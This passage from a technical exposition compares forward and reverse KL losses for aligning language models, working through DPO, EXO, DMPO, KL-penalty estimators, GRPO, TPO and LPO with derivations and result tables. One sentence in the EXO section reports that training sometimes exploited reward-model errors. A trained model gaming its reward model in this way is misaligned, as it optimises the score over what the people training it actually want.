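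In the forward KL, only the term $-\sum_i w_i\log P_{\theta,i}$ depends on $\theta$. Its derivative with respect to $s_k$ is $-w_k+P_{\theta,k}\sum_i w_i$, and the $w_i$ add up to one, so

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,P_\theta)=\sum_{k=1}^K\big(P_{\theta,k}-w_k\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x).$$

For the reverse KL, let $d_i=\log P_{\theta,i}-\log w_i$, and let $\bar d=\sum_iP_{\theta,i}\,d_i$ be its average under the policy's set distribution, which is the loss itself. Differentiating the factor $P_{\theta,i}$ in this sum gives $P_{\theta,k}(d_k-\bar d)$. Differentiating $d_i$ gives $\sum_iP_{\theta,i}(\mathbb{1}[i=k]-P_{\theta,k})$, which is zero. The result is

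$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}(P_\theta\,\|\,w)=\sum_{k=1}^K P_{\theta,k}\big(d_k-\bar d\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x),$$

which matches the formula in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*. If $\beta_\pi$ is not 1, it multiplies both gradients.

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so a negative weight raises a response's log-probability and a positive weight lowers it. The table gives the weights for the earlier example of three responses with rewards 2, 1 and 0.

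| Situation | Forward KL weights | Reverse KL weights |
|---|---|---|
| Policy equals reference, $\beta=1$ | (−0.332, 0.089, 0.243) | (−0.333, 0, 0.333) |
| Best response's share is 0.001, the others' 0.4995 each, $\beta=1$ | (−0.664, 0.255, 0.409) | (−0.008, −0.246, 0.254) |
| Policy equals reference, $\beta=0.05$ | (−0.667, 0.333, 0.333) | (−6.67, 0, 6.67) |

In the first row, the forward KL lowers the second response because its share has to fall from 0.333 to 0.245, while the reverse KL does not change it. The two softmax normalisers cancel in $d_k-\bar d$, leaving $s_k-r_k/\beta$ minus its average under $P_\theta$. So when all the log-ratios are zero, a response with an average reward gets no weight.

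The most important difference is in the second row, where the policy gives almost no probability to the best response. The forward KL pushes that response back up with a weight of 0.664. The reverse weight is more than 80 times smaller because it contains the factor $P_{\theta,k}$, and the first steps under the reverse KL mostly move probability from the third response to the second. The reverse KL pushes harder on rare bad responses, however. If a response has a share of 0.01 and a target share of 0.00001, and the other responses' shares are proportional to their targets, the forward weight is 0.01 and the reverse weight is 0.07.

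The forward weights in the third row stay below 1 in absolute value, as they always do, because the rewards enter through a softmax. The reverse weights contain $r_k/\beta$ directly, so they are unbounded. A single extreme reward score can therefore dominate a batch under the reverse KL, unless the optimiser clips or rescales the gradient.

### DPO as the forward case

If a person preferred the first response of a pair to the second, the DPO loss for that pair is $-\log\sigma(\beta(s_1-s_2))$. The expression inside the logarithm is the policy's share $P_{\theta,1}$ for $K=2$ and $\beta_\pi=\beta$. Now use a *hard label* as the target, meaning that $w=(1,0)$. The forward KL is

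$$1\cdot\log\frac{1}{P_{\theta,1}}+0=-\log P_{\theta,1}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(s_1-s_2)\big),$$

which is the DPO loss. Its gradient weights are $-(1-P_{\theta,1})$ and $1-P_{\theta,1}$, times $\beta$. DPO therefore pushes hardest on pairs that the policy orders wrongly and has little effect on pairs that it already separates well.

*Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* generalises DPO by replacing the sigmoid with a softmax over $K$ responses and the hard label with $w$. The paper proves that the gradient of this loss equals that of the full forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, in the limit of infinitely many responses (taking $\beta_\pi=1$ for simplicity). The theorem does not cover ordinary DPO, which has two responses and a hard label, but the identity above holds exactly for it. *Listwise Policy Optimization* also has a forward-KL variant for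 $K$ responses.

### What hard labels do in each direction

People disagree about which response is better, and one person's choice can vary. Suppose people prefer the first response of a pair with probability $q$, and the training data contain many hard labels for that pair. Forward and reverse KL average these labels differently. This follows from the loss formulas and is not a result from the EXO or DPO papers.

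Let $p$ be the policy's share for the first response. The average forward loss is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p=q$, so the policy's share settles at the true choice probability $q$. If people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model, then $q=\sigma(r_1-r_2)$, and the log-ratios satisfy $\beta(s_1-s_2)=r_1-r_2$, as they do under $\pi^*$.

For the reverse KL, take EXO's smoothed labels of $1-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. *MaD-RL* (2026), which trains language models to match known distributions, also smooths peaked targets in its reverse-KL experiments. The average reverse loss is

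$$p\log p+(1-p)\log(1-p)-p\big[q\log(1-\varepsilon)+(1-q)\log\varepsilon\big]-(1-p)\big[q\log\varepsilon+(1-q)\log(1-\varepsilon)\big].$$

Setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=(2q-1)\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

The forward KL averages the labels, while the reverse KL averages their logarithms, and the logarithm of a tiny $\varepsilon$ is a large negative number. For $q=0.75$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the reverse KL gives log-odds of $0.5\log 99\approx2.3$, so the policy's share is about 0.91 instead of 0.75.

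| True choice probability $q$ | Forward KL, hard labels | Reverse KL, $\varepsilon=0.1$ | Reverse KL, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | Reverse KL, $\varepsilon=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.996 |

At EXO's setting of $\varepsilon=0.001$, a three-to-one majority ($q=0.75$) becomes a share of 97%. Setting $\varepsilon=0.1$ gives the correct share at this $q$, but no single value of $\varepsilon$ is correct for every $q$. EXO's proof that its loss follows the RLHF gradient does not cover this version, because it assumes that $w$ comes from a reward model.

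The calculation assumes many labels per pair, or a policy that generalises across similar pairs, but preference datasets often have only one label per pair. A policy that fits each of those pairs separately can keep reducing the DPO loss by widening the gap between the log-ratios, whereas the smoothed reverse KL has its minimum at odds of 999 to 1. Smoothing the labels in the forward KL would also put its minimum at a finite gap.

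When the noise is in the reward scores, the reverse KL does better than the forward KL. Suppose the true reward gap between two responses is 1 at $\beta=1$, but repeated scoring gives gaps of 3 and −1 equally often, as a judge model with random outputs might. The correct share for the first response is $\sigma(1)\approx0.73$. The reverse KL averages the logarithms of the targets, and therefore the scores, so it gives 0.73. The forward KL averages $\sigma(3)$ and $\sigma(-1)$, which gives 0.61. A deterministic reward model repeats the same error each time, so neither direction can average it out for a given pair.

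### A policy that cannot represent its target

With soft targets from a fixed reward model, the case for the reverse KL depends on limits to what the policy can represent. *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* argues that $\pi^*$ depends on the reward for a finished text, but a language model generates the first token before the rest exists. To give that token its probability under $\pi^*$, the policy would need to account for the scores of all possible continuations. The paper cites a 2021 proof by Lin and colleagues that models which generate token by token cannot represent every distribution defined by scoring whole texts.

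A toy case shows how each direction behaves under such a limit. The target gives the two-letter responses AA and BB a probability of 0.49 each, and AB and BA 0.01 each. The policy must choose its two letters independently. The forward KL is smallest when the policy chooses A half of the time for each letter. All four responses then have a probability of 0.25, so half of the policy's output is AB or BA, which the target almost excludes. The reverse KL has two equally good minima. In one, the policy writes AA about 95% of the time and almost never writes BB. In the other, AA and BB are swapped.

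The EXO paper calls these behaviours mean-seeking and mode-seeking, where a *mode* is a region of high probability. It argues for the mode-seeking solution because users judge a model by the responses it produces, not the ones it leaves out. It acknowledges that the forward KL gives more variety, but argues that this is useful only if the extra responses are good. The reverse KL also retains some variety because it includes the policy's entropy.

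The toy policy fails because it cannot take its first letter into account when choosing the second. A real language model conditions on earlier letters, so it could represent this target perfectly. The argument therefore needs evidence that the limits of real language models are large enough to matter.

### EXO's experiments

EXO's paper tested this in 2024 on models of up to 6 billion parameters. For summarising Reddit posts (the TL;DR dataset) and for helpful dialogue (Anthropic's HH dataset), both the policy and the reward model started from Pythia-2.8B. GPT-4 compared each method's output with the response that people had preferred in the dataset:

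| Method | Training signal | Win rate, TL;DR | Win rate, dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | human pairs | 30.5% | 37.0% |
| EXO, $K=2$ | human pairs | 55.0% | 51.0% |
| Generalised DPO (forward KL), $K=4$ | reward model | 41.0% | 49.0% |
| EXO (reverse KL), $K=4$ | reward model | 64.0% | 60.0% |
| PPO | reward model | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| Best of 128 | reward model | 60.0% | 63.0% |

The last method involves no further training. For every query, it draws 128 responses from the supervised fine-tuned model and returns the one with the highest score, which takes a lot of compute.

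The two rows with $K=4$ give the cleanest comparison of directions, since they use the same target, $\beta_\pi$, learning rate and number of epochs. The reverse KL leads by 23 points on summaries and 11 on dialogue. With 100 prompts per comparison, each win rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so the gap on summaries is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap on dialogue could be. The reverse KL also scores higher when the reward model is used as the judge on 512 prompts, with 76.4% against 39.8% on summaries and 87.2% against 81.3% on dialogue.

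Using the same settings for both losses does not necessarily make the comparison fair. The paper justifies $\beta_\pi=0.5$ and $\beta_r=0.1$ with a search that measured EXO's performance, then applies them to the forward loss too.

The comparison on human pairs is harder to interpret because the two losses also have different optimal policies. By the formulas above, with $q=0.75$ and $\beta_\pi=0.5$, the log-ratios differ by 2.2 at DPO's optimum and by 6.9 at EXO's. EXO also keeps pushing for longer as the preferred response gains share. At a share of 0.9, that response's weight (before the factor $\beta_\pi$) has magnitude 0.10 under DPO and 0.42 under EXO. Some of EXO's lead on human pairs may therefore come from a stronger push away from the reference policy.

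An experiment on film reviews addresses this by plotting each checkpoint's average reward against its KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, which measures how far the policy moved. GPT-2 large had to continue reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. EXO earned more reward than the other methods at the same KL. The generalised DPO loss beat ordinary DPO at $K=4$, but its curve got worse at $K=8$, while EXO's curves began to converge as $K$ grew. This decline would be expected if the forward KL has a worse optimum for a limited policy, because a larger set approximates the full forward KL more closely, but it is a single comparison on one task with a small model.

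The paper also samples 256 responses to one prompt from the fine-tuned model and compares how much the trained policies and the ideal policy favour each response. EXO's policy was close to the ideal on likely responses, whereas DPO's gave too much probability to unlikely ones. Both policies had trained on preference pairs, so the difference in labels could contribute here too. The plot also does not distinguish a policy that cannot represent $\pi^*$ from one that has not trained long enough.

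On instruction following with the largest model, ChatGLM2-6B, EXO beat its closest competitor by 10 percentage points according to GPT-4 and by 5 according to human judges. In some cases, training still exploited errors in the reward model. According to the paper, an accurate reward model matters more for PPO and EXO because a mode-seeking policy concentrates on whatever the reward model scores highest.

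### Does the direction or the target decide diversity?

Much of the later discussion treats concentration on one kind of answer, which EXO favors, as a defect called *mode collapse*, and often blames the reverse KL for it. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the direction of the KL is usually the wrong explanation. When they fit a two-parameter bell curve to a target with several peaks, the reverse KL fit covers one peak and the forward KL fit spreads out, as the textbooks say. When they fit a distribution with a separate probability for every outcome, both directions recover the whole target. They consider large language models closer to this flexible case, where a trained policy is only as diverse as its target.

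They point out that the RLHF target can lack diversity even when rewards are equal, since such responses keep their reference odds at any $\beta$. If one correct proof is 1,000 times rarer than another, it stays 1,000 times rarer. If the rewards differ and the better response $y_2$ is the rarer one, the two become equally probable under $\pi^*$ when

$$r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1)=\beta\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)\big].$$

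In the simulation, the rewards are 0.75 and 1, and the reference log-probabilities are −4.05 and −5.95, which gives $\beta\approx0.13$. As expected, the trained policy assigned higher probability to the common response at $\beta=0.15$ and to the rare one at $\beta=0.10$. Lowering $\beta$ further mainly replaces one dominant response with another.

The direction of the penalty in the RLHF objective is a separate matter from the direction of the loss over the sampled set. If the penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, the optimal policy within the reference policy's support is

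$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\Lambda(x)-r(x,y)},$$

where $\Lambda(x)$ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. Responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds here too, so turning the penalty around does not rescue a rare correct answer. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, blame the usual reverse-KL penalty for a common problem in reinforcement learning with checked answers: accuracy on a single attempt rises, but the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds falls. They recommend other divergences. Since changing the penalty also changes the target, an improvement of this kind would not show which way round a set loss should be.

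The remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose, called MARA, changes the rewards and leaves the loss alone. It selects all responses whose reward reaches a threshold, takes the one most probable under the reference policy as an anchor $z$, and gives every selected response $y$ the reward

$$\bar r(x,y)=r(x,z)+\beta\big[\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big].$$

All selected responses then have the same probability under the new target. They report that this made the outputs of language models and chemical models more diverse with no loss of quality. They used the new rewards in reinforcement learning, but the same rewards could define $w$. In the three-response example, with reference log-probabilities of −110, −100 and −105, $\beta=1$ and a threshold of 1, the new rewards are 11, 1 and 0. The first response gets more than 99.9% of $w$ because its probability has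 to rise by a factor of 22,000 relative to the second's to match it.

Dymetman argues that direction matters because the reverse KL makes a policy collapse when it cannot reach its target, as in his example with three correct responses out of five. Direction also limits which targets are possible. The natural target for a right-or-wrong reward is the reference policy conditioned on a correct answer, which gives wrong answers zero probability. The forward KL to this target is finite as long as the policy gives every correct answer some probability, but the reverse KL is infinite for any policy that can make a mistake. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes collapse to maximising average reward, which a KL penalty only counteracts, rather than to either direction of the KL. Its proposed fix divides each outcome's reward by the policy's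 probability of producing it.

These positions rest on different assumptions about the policy, so they conflict less than they seem to. If the policy can represent $\pi^*$ and training converges, GX-Chen and colleagues are right that only the target matters. The direction of the KL matters in the way that EXO's paper and Dymetman describe if the policy cannot represent $\pi^*$. Many training runs stop before convergence, and in those runs the gradients above matter even for a flexible policy, because the reverse KL is slow to restore a good response whose probability has fallen close to zero.

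### Matching by squared error

*Beyond Mode Collapse* tests the mode-covering idea on current reasoning methods. It attributes the loss of diversity under GRPO to the reverse KL and proposes DMPO, which adds the term $\frac1K\sum_i(w_i-q_i)^2$ to GRPO's loss for each group of $K$ responses sampled from the current policy. The target is $w=\mathrm{softmax}(r/\beta)$, and the policy's distribution $q$ is a softmax of each response's average log-probability per token, with no reference policy. The paper presents the added term as a stable approximation to the forward KL, whose gradient has the coefficient $w_i/q_i$, which grows without limit as $q_i$ approaches zero.

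That coefficient multiplies $\nabla_\theta q_i$, however, which itself shrinks with $q_i$. Written in terms of the softmax inputs, the forward KL has the bounded weight $q_k-w_k$. The same derivation for the squared error gives

$$\frac{2}{K}\,q_k\Big[(q_k-w_k)-\sum_iq_i(q_i-w_i)\Big],$$

which contains the factor $q_k$, as the reverse KL does. For the neglected best response in the table of weights, with a share of 0.001, the squared error has a weight of 0.0007 in size, compared with 0.008 for the reverse KL and 0.664 for the forward KL. The squared error thus lacks the forward KL's strong pull back towards neglected good responses. Averaging over tokens makes such tiny shares uncommon, but it also changes the optimum. The paper concludes that a perfect match makes the policy proportional to $\exp(r/\beta)$. With averages, a reward gap of 0.5 at $\beta=1$ requires a log-probability gap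 of 50, not 0.5, between two responses of 100 tokens each.

DMPO improved results. The main tests use ten hard optimisation problems, such as finding short tours through a set of cities, and measure solution quality relative to a standard heuristic, counting invalid answers as zero. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DMPO scored 43.1% to GRPO's 38.4% on problems given as images, and 43.9% to 40.1% on text versions. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.5% to 44.5%.

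Mode covering is a doubtful explanation for these gains. According to the paper, plain GRPO corresponds to a temperature near zero, where the target is a single best response, and minimising either KL to such a target would produce collapse. DMPO works best with a temperature around 1 and rewards between 0 and roughly 1.1, so the target gives the best response at most about three times the probability of the worst. DMPO therefore changes both the target and the divergence, and the much flatter target alone could explain the improvement.

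The ablations do not settle the question because they compare the squared error with the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of the KL) but not with forward or reverse KL. The matching term without GRPO scored 38.5%, practically the same as GRPO alone, and the Jensen–Shannon version scored 38.6%. The paper also reports that DMPO's policy had lower entropy than GRPO's. It describes this as "structured diversity", but lower entropy means the policy was more certain of its next token, which is unexpected for a method that works by spreading probability over more solutions.

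## How the loss relates to policy-gradient reinforcement learning

A policy-gradient method samples responses from the current policy and changes the log-probability of each one in proportion to how far its score lies above or below a baseline. In the RLHF objective $J$ the score includes the KL penalty, so for one prompt the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\beta\,s(y)-b\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

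Here $s(y)$ is the log-ratio of the policy to the reference policy. The baseline $b$ can be any number that does not depend on $y$. It does not change the gradient estimate's average, because $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ averages to zero under the policy, but a good choice makes the estimate less noisy. PPO and GRPO both build on this formula, and the reverse-KL set loss also leads to it.

### The set loss with many samples

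Theorem 3.2 of *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* concerns the limit of infinitely many responses. With $\beta_\pi=1$ it states that, for every $\theta$,

$$\lim_{K\to\infty}\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)\big]=-\frac1\beta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_x[J].$$

The first equality comes from the large-$K$ limit of the set loss derived earlier, and the second from the identity $J=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Splitting the temperature changes the factor to $-1/\beta_r$ and the objective to that of the blended policy.

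The gradient weights of the reverse KL give the same result more directly. The weight of response $y_k$ is $P_{\theta,k}(d_k-\bar d)$, where $d_k$ equals $s_k-r_k/\beta$ up to a constant that cancels. For large $K$, $P_{\theta,k}$ approaches $\frac1K\,\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and this ratio turns an average over the reference policy's responses into an average over the policy's own:

$$\sum_{k=1}^K P_{\theta,k}(d_k-\bar d)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)\ \to\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\Big(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}-\bar d\Big)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

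The right-hand side is the policy gradient times $-1/\beta$, with the average penalised reward as a built-in baseline. EXO is therefore an importance-weighted policy gradient.

The theorem holds at every $\theta$ and for any architecture, so it describes all of training, not only the end point, but it gives no rate of convergence. At the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy, the expected gradient for finite $K$ is exactly $(K-1)/K$ times the limit, because the mean that the loss subtracts from each response's reward includes that reward. This factor follows from the weights and is not a result in the paper. With $K=4$, the expected step has the right direction but is 25% too short. After the policy has moved, its set distribution is a ratio of two random quantities, so a small $K$ can also bias the direction.

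The theorem also does not limit the noise of the gradient. The paper motivates EXO by the high variance of reinforcement learning, but in the limit EXO's expected gradient is the same one that reinforcement learning estimates. Any practical advantage has to come from the normalised weights and the fixed samples. In the film-review task, EXO reached high, stable rewards in fewer training steps than PPO and DPO.

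### Why fixed samples allow ordinary backpropagation

When the parameters determine both a quantity and the distribution over which one averages it, the gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}[f_\theta(y)]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta f_\theta(y)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[f_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big].$$

Backpropagation computes only the first term, because it treats the sampled tokens as constants. In EXO, a frozen model generates the responses, so there is no second term and backpropagation gives the exact gradient of the loss on the set. The same holds for responses from the current policy, provided the code freezes a copy of that policy and uses the copy in the log-ratios. If the code used the live policy instead, every log-ratio would be zero for all $\theta$ and the gradient would vanish.

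Reinforcement learning code often overlooks the second term when it adds a KL penalty. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, analyse three common estimates of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from a response $y$ sampled from the policy. With $\rho=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi_\theta(y)$, they are

$$\text{K1}=-\log\rho,\qquad \text{K2}=\tfrac12(\log\rho)^2,\qquad \text{K3}=\rho-1-\log\rho.$$

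K1 and K3 both equal the KL on average, and K3 is usually less noisy. Differentiating K1 gives $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, which averages to zero, so using K1 as a penalty this way adds noise without keeping the policy close to the reference. Differentiating K3 gives, on average, the gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which has the two distributions in the wrong order. K2 is a biased estimate of the KL, but its gradient is correct on average.

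The effect of K3 comes entirely from the term $\rho-1$, which averages zero and is there only to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by 5 would make the penalty's gradient five times as strong without changing the estimate's average. In small exact test problems with a reward and a K3 penalty in the loss, Tang and Munos found that the policy converged to $\beta\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\Lambda-r)$, the optimum for the reversed penalty, instead of $\pi^*$. They identify the use of K3 in the loss in the open-source libraries TRL and Open Instruct and in GRPO's published pseudocode.

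Another option is to subtract the estimate from the reward as a constant, which computes only the second term. This is correct for K1, whose first term is zero. For K3 it gives the gradient of the reverse KL minus that of $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, and the difference can have the wrong sign. In the earlier case, the policy gives two responses probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. If the reference policy gives each 0.5 and the only parameter is the log odds of the first response, the correct gradient is 0.045. Because this is positive, gradient descent makes the first response less likely and moves the policy back towards the reference.

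Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested both placements by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset with five responses per prompt and several values of $\beta$. The table shows their results next to the gradients in the two-response case.

| Estimate and placement | Expected gradient (correct: 0.045) | Training in Shah and colleagues |
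|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | 0.045 | stable |
| K1 in the loss | 0 | unstable |
| K3 in the reward | −0.44 | collapse |
| K3 in the loss | 0.49 | stable |

Putting K3 in the reward would push this policy further from the reference, which may explain the collapse. K3 in the loss is about ten times too strong here, but its minimum is still at the reference policy. Training with K1 in the loss should resemble training without a penalty. In the experiments, it was unstable at $\beta=0.1$ and 1 with Qwen, and at every value except 0.1 with Llama. This irregular pattern is consistent with the explanation that K1 in the loss adds noise. Shah and colleagues report that the unbiased setting also produced models that did better on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. They did not test K2.

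Many implementations also compute the KL penalty token by token. Tang and Munos show that this gives only part of the gradient, because an early token affects which later tokens the policy produces and therefore the KL at those positions. A set loss avoids this error because it differentiates the log-probabilities of complete, fixed responses.

### A policy-gradient step as a reverse-KL step

Group-based methods such as GRPO draw $K$ responses to a prompt and convert each reward into an *advantage* $A_k$, the reward minus the group's mean, sometimes divided by a scale. Qu and colleagues prove a converse to EXO's theorem that needs no limit. If the advantages add up to zero and the policy still equals the sampling policy, then

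$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K A_k\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid x)=-\nabla_\theta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta\,\|\,\mathrm{softmax}(A)\big).$$

The result follows from substituting zero for every log-ratio in the reverse-KL weights. This gives $P_{\theta,k}=1/K$ and $d_k=-A_k$ up to a constant. Subtracting the average $\bar d$ removes the constant, so the weight is $-A_k/K$.

In the example with rewards 2, 1 and 0, the advantages are 1, 0 and −1. The policy gradient therefore weights the three log-probabilities by 1/3, 0 and −1/3, raising the first and lowering the third. The reverse-KL weights calculated earlier were (−0.333, 0, 0.333), and gradient descent reverses their signs, so the two steps agree.

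Subtracting the group's mean reward $\mu$ from every reward does not change their softmax, so an advantage of $(r-\mu)/\tau$ has the target $\mathrm{softmax}(r/\tau)$, with $\tau$ as the temperature. The table lists the targets for four methods. GRPO divides $r-\mu$ by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, $\sigma$. Dr. GRPO omits this division, and MaxRL divides by $\mu$ instead. RLOO subtracts the mean reward of the other responses, which is equivalent to Dr. GRPO with $\tau=(K-1)/K$, where $K$ is the number of responses in the group. The last three columns give the target's total probability for correct answers, calculated from the formulas with $K=8$ and rewards of 1 or 0, and with $\tau=1$ in the first row.

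| Method | Advantage | Implicit target | 1 of 8 correct | 4 of 8 correct | 7 of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO, RLOO | $r-\mu$ (RLOO: up to a factor) | $\mathrm{softmax}(r)$, approximately for RLOO | 28% | 73% | 95% |
| GRPO | $(r-\mu)/\sigma$ | $\mathrm{softmax}(r/\sigma)$ | 75% | 88% | 99% |
| MaxRL | $(r-\mu)/\mu$ | $\mathrm{softmax}(r/\mu)$ | 99.8% | 88% | 96% |

MaxRL's target is sharpest when correct answers are rare. GRPO's target is sharp when nearly all the responses are right or nearly all are wrong. In both methods the temperature varies across prompts and during training, so neither target corresponds to a reward-tilted distribution with one fixed $\beta$.

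Different functions can have the same gradient at a single point, so the word "target" needs some caution. A forward-KL step has weights $P_{\theta,k}-w_k$, so in the three-response example a forward KL towards $(\tfrac23,\tfrac13,0)$ gives the same first step as a reverse KL towards $(0.665,0.245,0.090)$. Qu and colleagues choose one of several interpretations of the policy gradient that are consistent with the algebra.

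The equality also fails once the policy differs from the one that sampled the responses, as happens when a method takes several gradient steps on the same responses. Policy-gradient methods then multiply each advantage by the ratio of the new probability to the old one. Let $\delta$ be the largest distance of these ratios from 1. For small $\delta$, the policy-gradient and reverse-KL weights differ by at most a constant times $\delta(1+\max_k|A_k|)/K$. The policy gradient lacks the reverse-KL loss's normalisation over the set of responses and its term that pulls unequal log-ratios together.

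Suppose that in the example the ratios have reached $e$, 1 and $1/e$. The policy's set distribution then equals the target, and the reverse KL has zero gradient. The unclipped policy gradient still raises the probability of the first response with weight 0.91 and lowers that of the third with weight 0.12. GRPO and PPO limit this by clipping, which stops the update from pushing a token's probability further once its ratio leaves a preset range that does not depend on how far away the target is.

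### Target Policy Optimization

In each round, Kaddour's TPO computes an explicit target, the distribution $q$ described earlier, from a frozen copy of the policy. It then takes one or more gradient steps on the cross-entropy from $q$ to the policy's distribution $p$, keeping $q$ fixed. The gradient with respect to each response's log-probability is $p_i-q_i$, so it shrinks as the policy nears the target.

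The largest gains came on the synthetic task described earlier, in which a small transformer receives a reward only if its entire output is correct. The table gives the percentage of outputs with any mistake after training with each method on the same number of prompts.

| Output length | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPO | 6.9 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| GRPO | 14.5 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 50.4 |
| PPO | 12.0 | 26.3 | 90.6 | over 95 |

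PPO uses one response per prompt here and the other two methods use eight, so Kaddour repeated the comparison with an equal number of responses. At length 10, TPO then had an error of 19.0% and GRPO 48.7%. TPO's error had been 7.4% in the first comparison, although only the single-response methods changed, according to the description of the set-up. The figures therefore seem to vary a good deal between sets of runs, but TPO had the lowest error at every length both times. When each token received its own reward, every method learned the basic task and TPO was mainly faster. With a vocabulary of 16, TPO reached 1% error in 102 steps, compared with 148 for GRPO and 259 for PPO.

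Part of the difference lies in how strongly each method updates on hard prompts. For a prompt with ten possible answers, all of them in the set, Kaddour derives an update strength of $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for GRPO and $27p/(1+27p)$ for TPO, where $p$ is the current probability of the correct answer and 27 is the paper's rounded constant. At $p=0.1$ these are 0.33 and 0.73, so more of each TPO step goes to prompts that the policy has not yet solved. For very hard prompts, where $p$ is below about 0.15%, GRPO's update is stronger by these formulas.

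Kaddour also varied the number of passes over each batch of responses from 1 to 16, using outputs of length 8 and 32 responses per set. TPO's final error stayed below 2.3% in every case, while GRPO's was 4.3% with one pass, 37.6% with two, 6.3% with four and 1.1% with sixteen. The fixed target gives TPO a point at which to stop, whereas GRPO's gradient stayed large even after its error had levelled off.

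Sets in which every response fails contribute nothing on the first pass, but they are useful on later passes. Once other prompts have changed the shared parameters, these sets pull the policy back towards the copy that produced them. GRPO's loss has a KL penalty with a similar effect, and when Kaddour removed all sets with equal rewards from that loss, GRPO's error rose from 6.3% to 29.7%.

The language-model tests used Qwen3-1.7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with 16 responses per prompt, and TPO and GRPO differed only in the loss. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, both methods ended at about 85–87% accuracy. TPO got there sooner, passing 50% on Qwen about ten steps before GRPO. On a graph-colouring puzzle with Qwen, GRPO scored near zero for 300 steps while TPO reached about 0.96. With the DeepSeek model, GRPO scored 0.81 and TPO 0.96. The puzzle scores come from training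 problems, so they measure how well the methods optimise rather than how well the models generalise. Kaddour leaves open whether the gains persist in models of 7 billion parameters or more.

### Listwise Policy Optimization

LPO, the method of Qu and colleagues, uses log-ratios where TPO uses raw probabilities. In each round, LPO samples $K$ responses from the current policy, computes $w=\mathrm{softmax}(r/\tau)$ from their reward scores $r$, and takes several gradient steps on either the forward or reverse KL between $w$ and $P_\theta$.

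The paper also bounds the progress of one round. Let $P_t$ be the policy's set distribution before the update. If the policy matches $w$ exactly, the average reward under its set distribution rises by

$$\tau\big[\mathrm{KL}(w\,\|\,P_t)+\mathrm{KL}(P_t\,\|\,w)\big].$$

In the three-response example with $\tau=1$, the two divergences are 0.266 and 0.309, and the average reward under the set distribution rises from 1 to 1.575, as the formula predicts. An imperfect match subtracts an error term from this gain. The guarantee covers only the sampled responses, reweighted by log-ratios, so new responses from the updated policy may not score higher.

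To test the loss separately from the choice of target, Qu and colleagues paired each version of LPO with a policy gradient at the same temperature, which is $\sigma$ for GRPO, 1 for Dr. GRPO and $\mu$ for MaxRL. They compared the training curves of these three pairs in five settings, for 15 comparisons in total. The settings were a number puzzle, mathematics with a 1.7- and an 8-billion-parameter model, programming, and geometry problems with images. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of a single attempt, and pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds.

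| Version of LPO | Better than the paired policy gradient on pass@1 | Better on pass@$k$ |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 13 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Reverse KL | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

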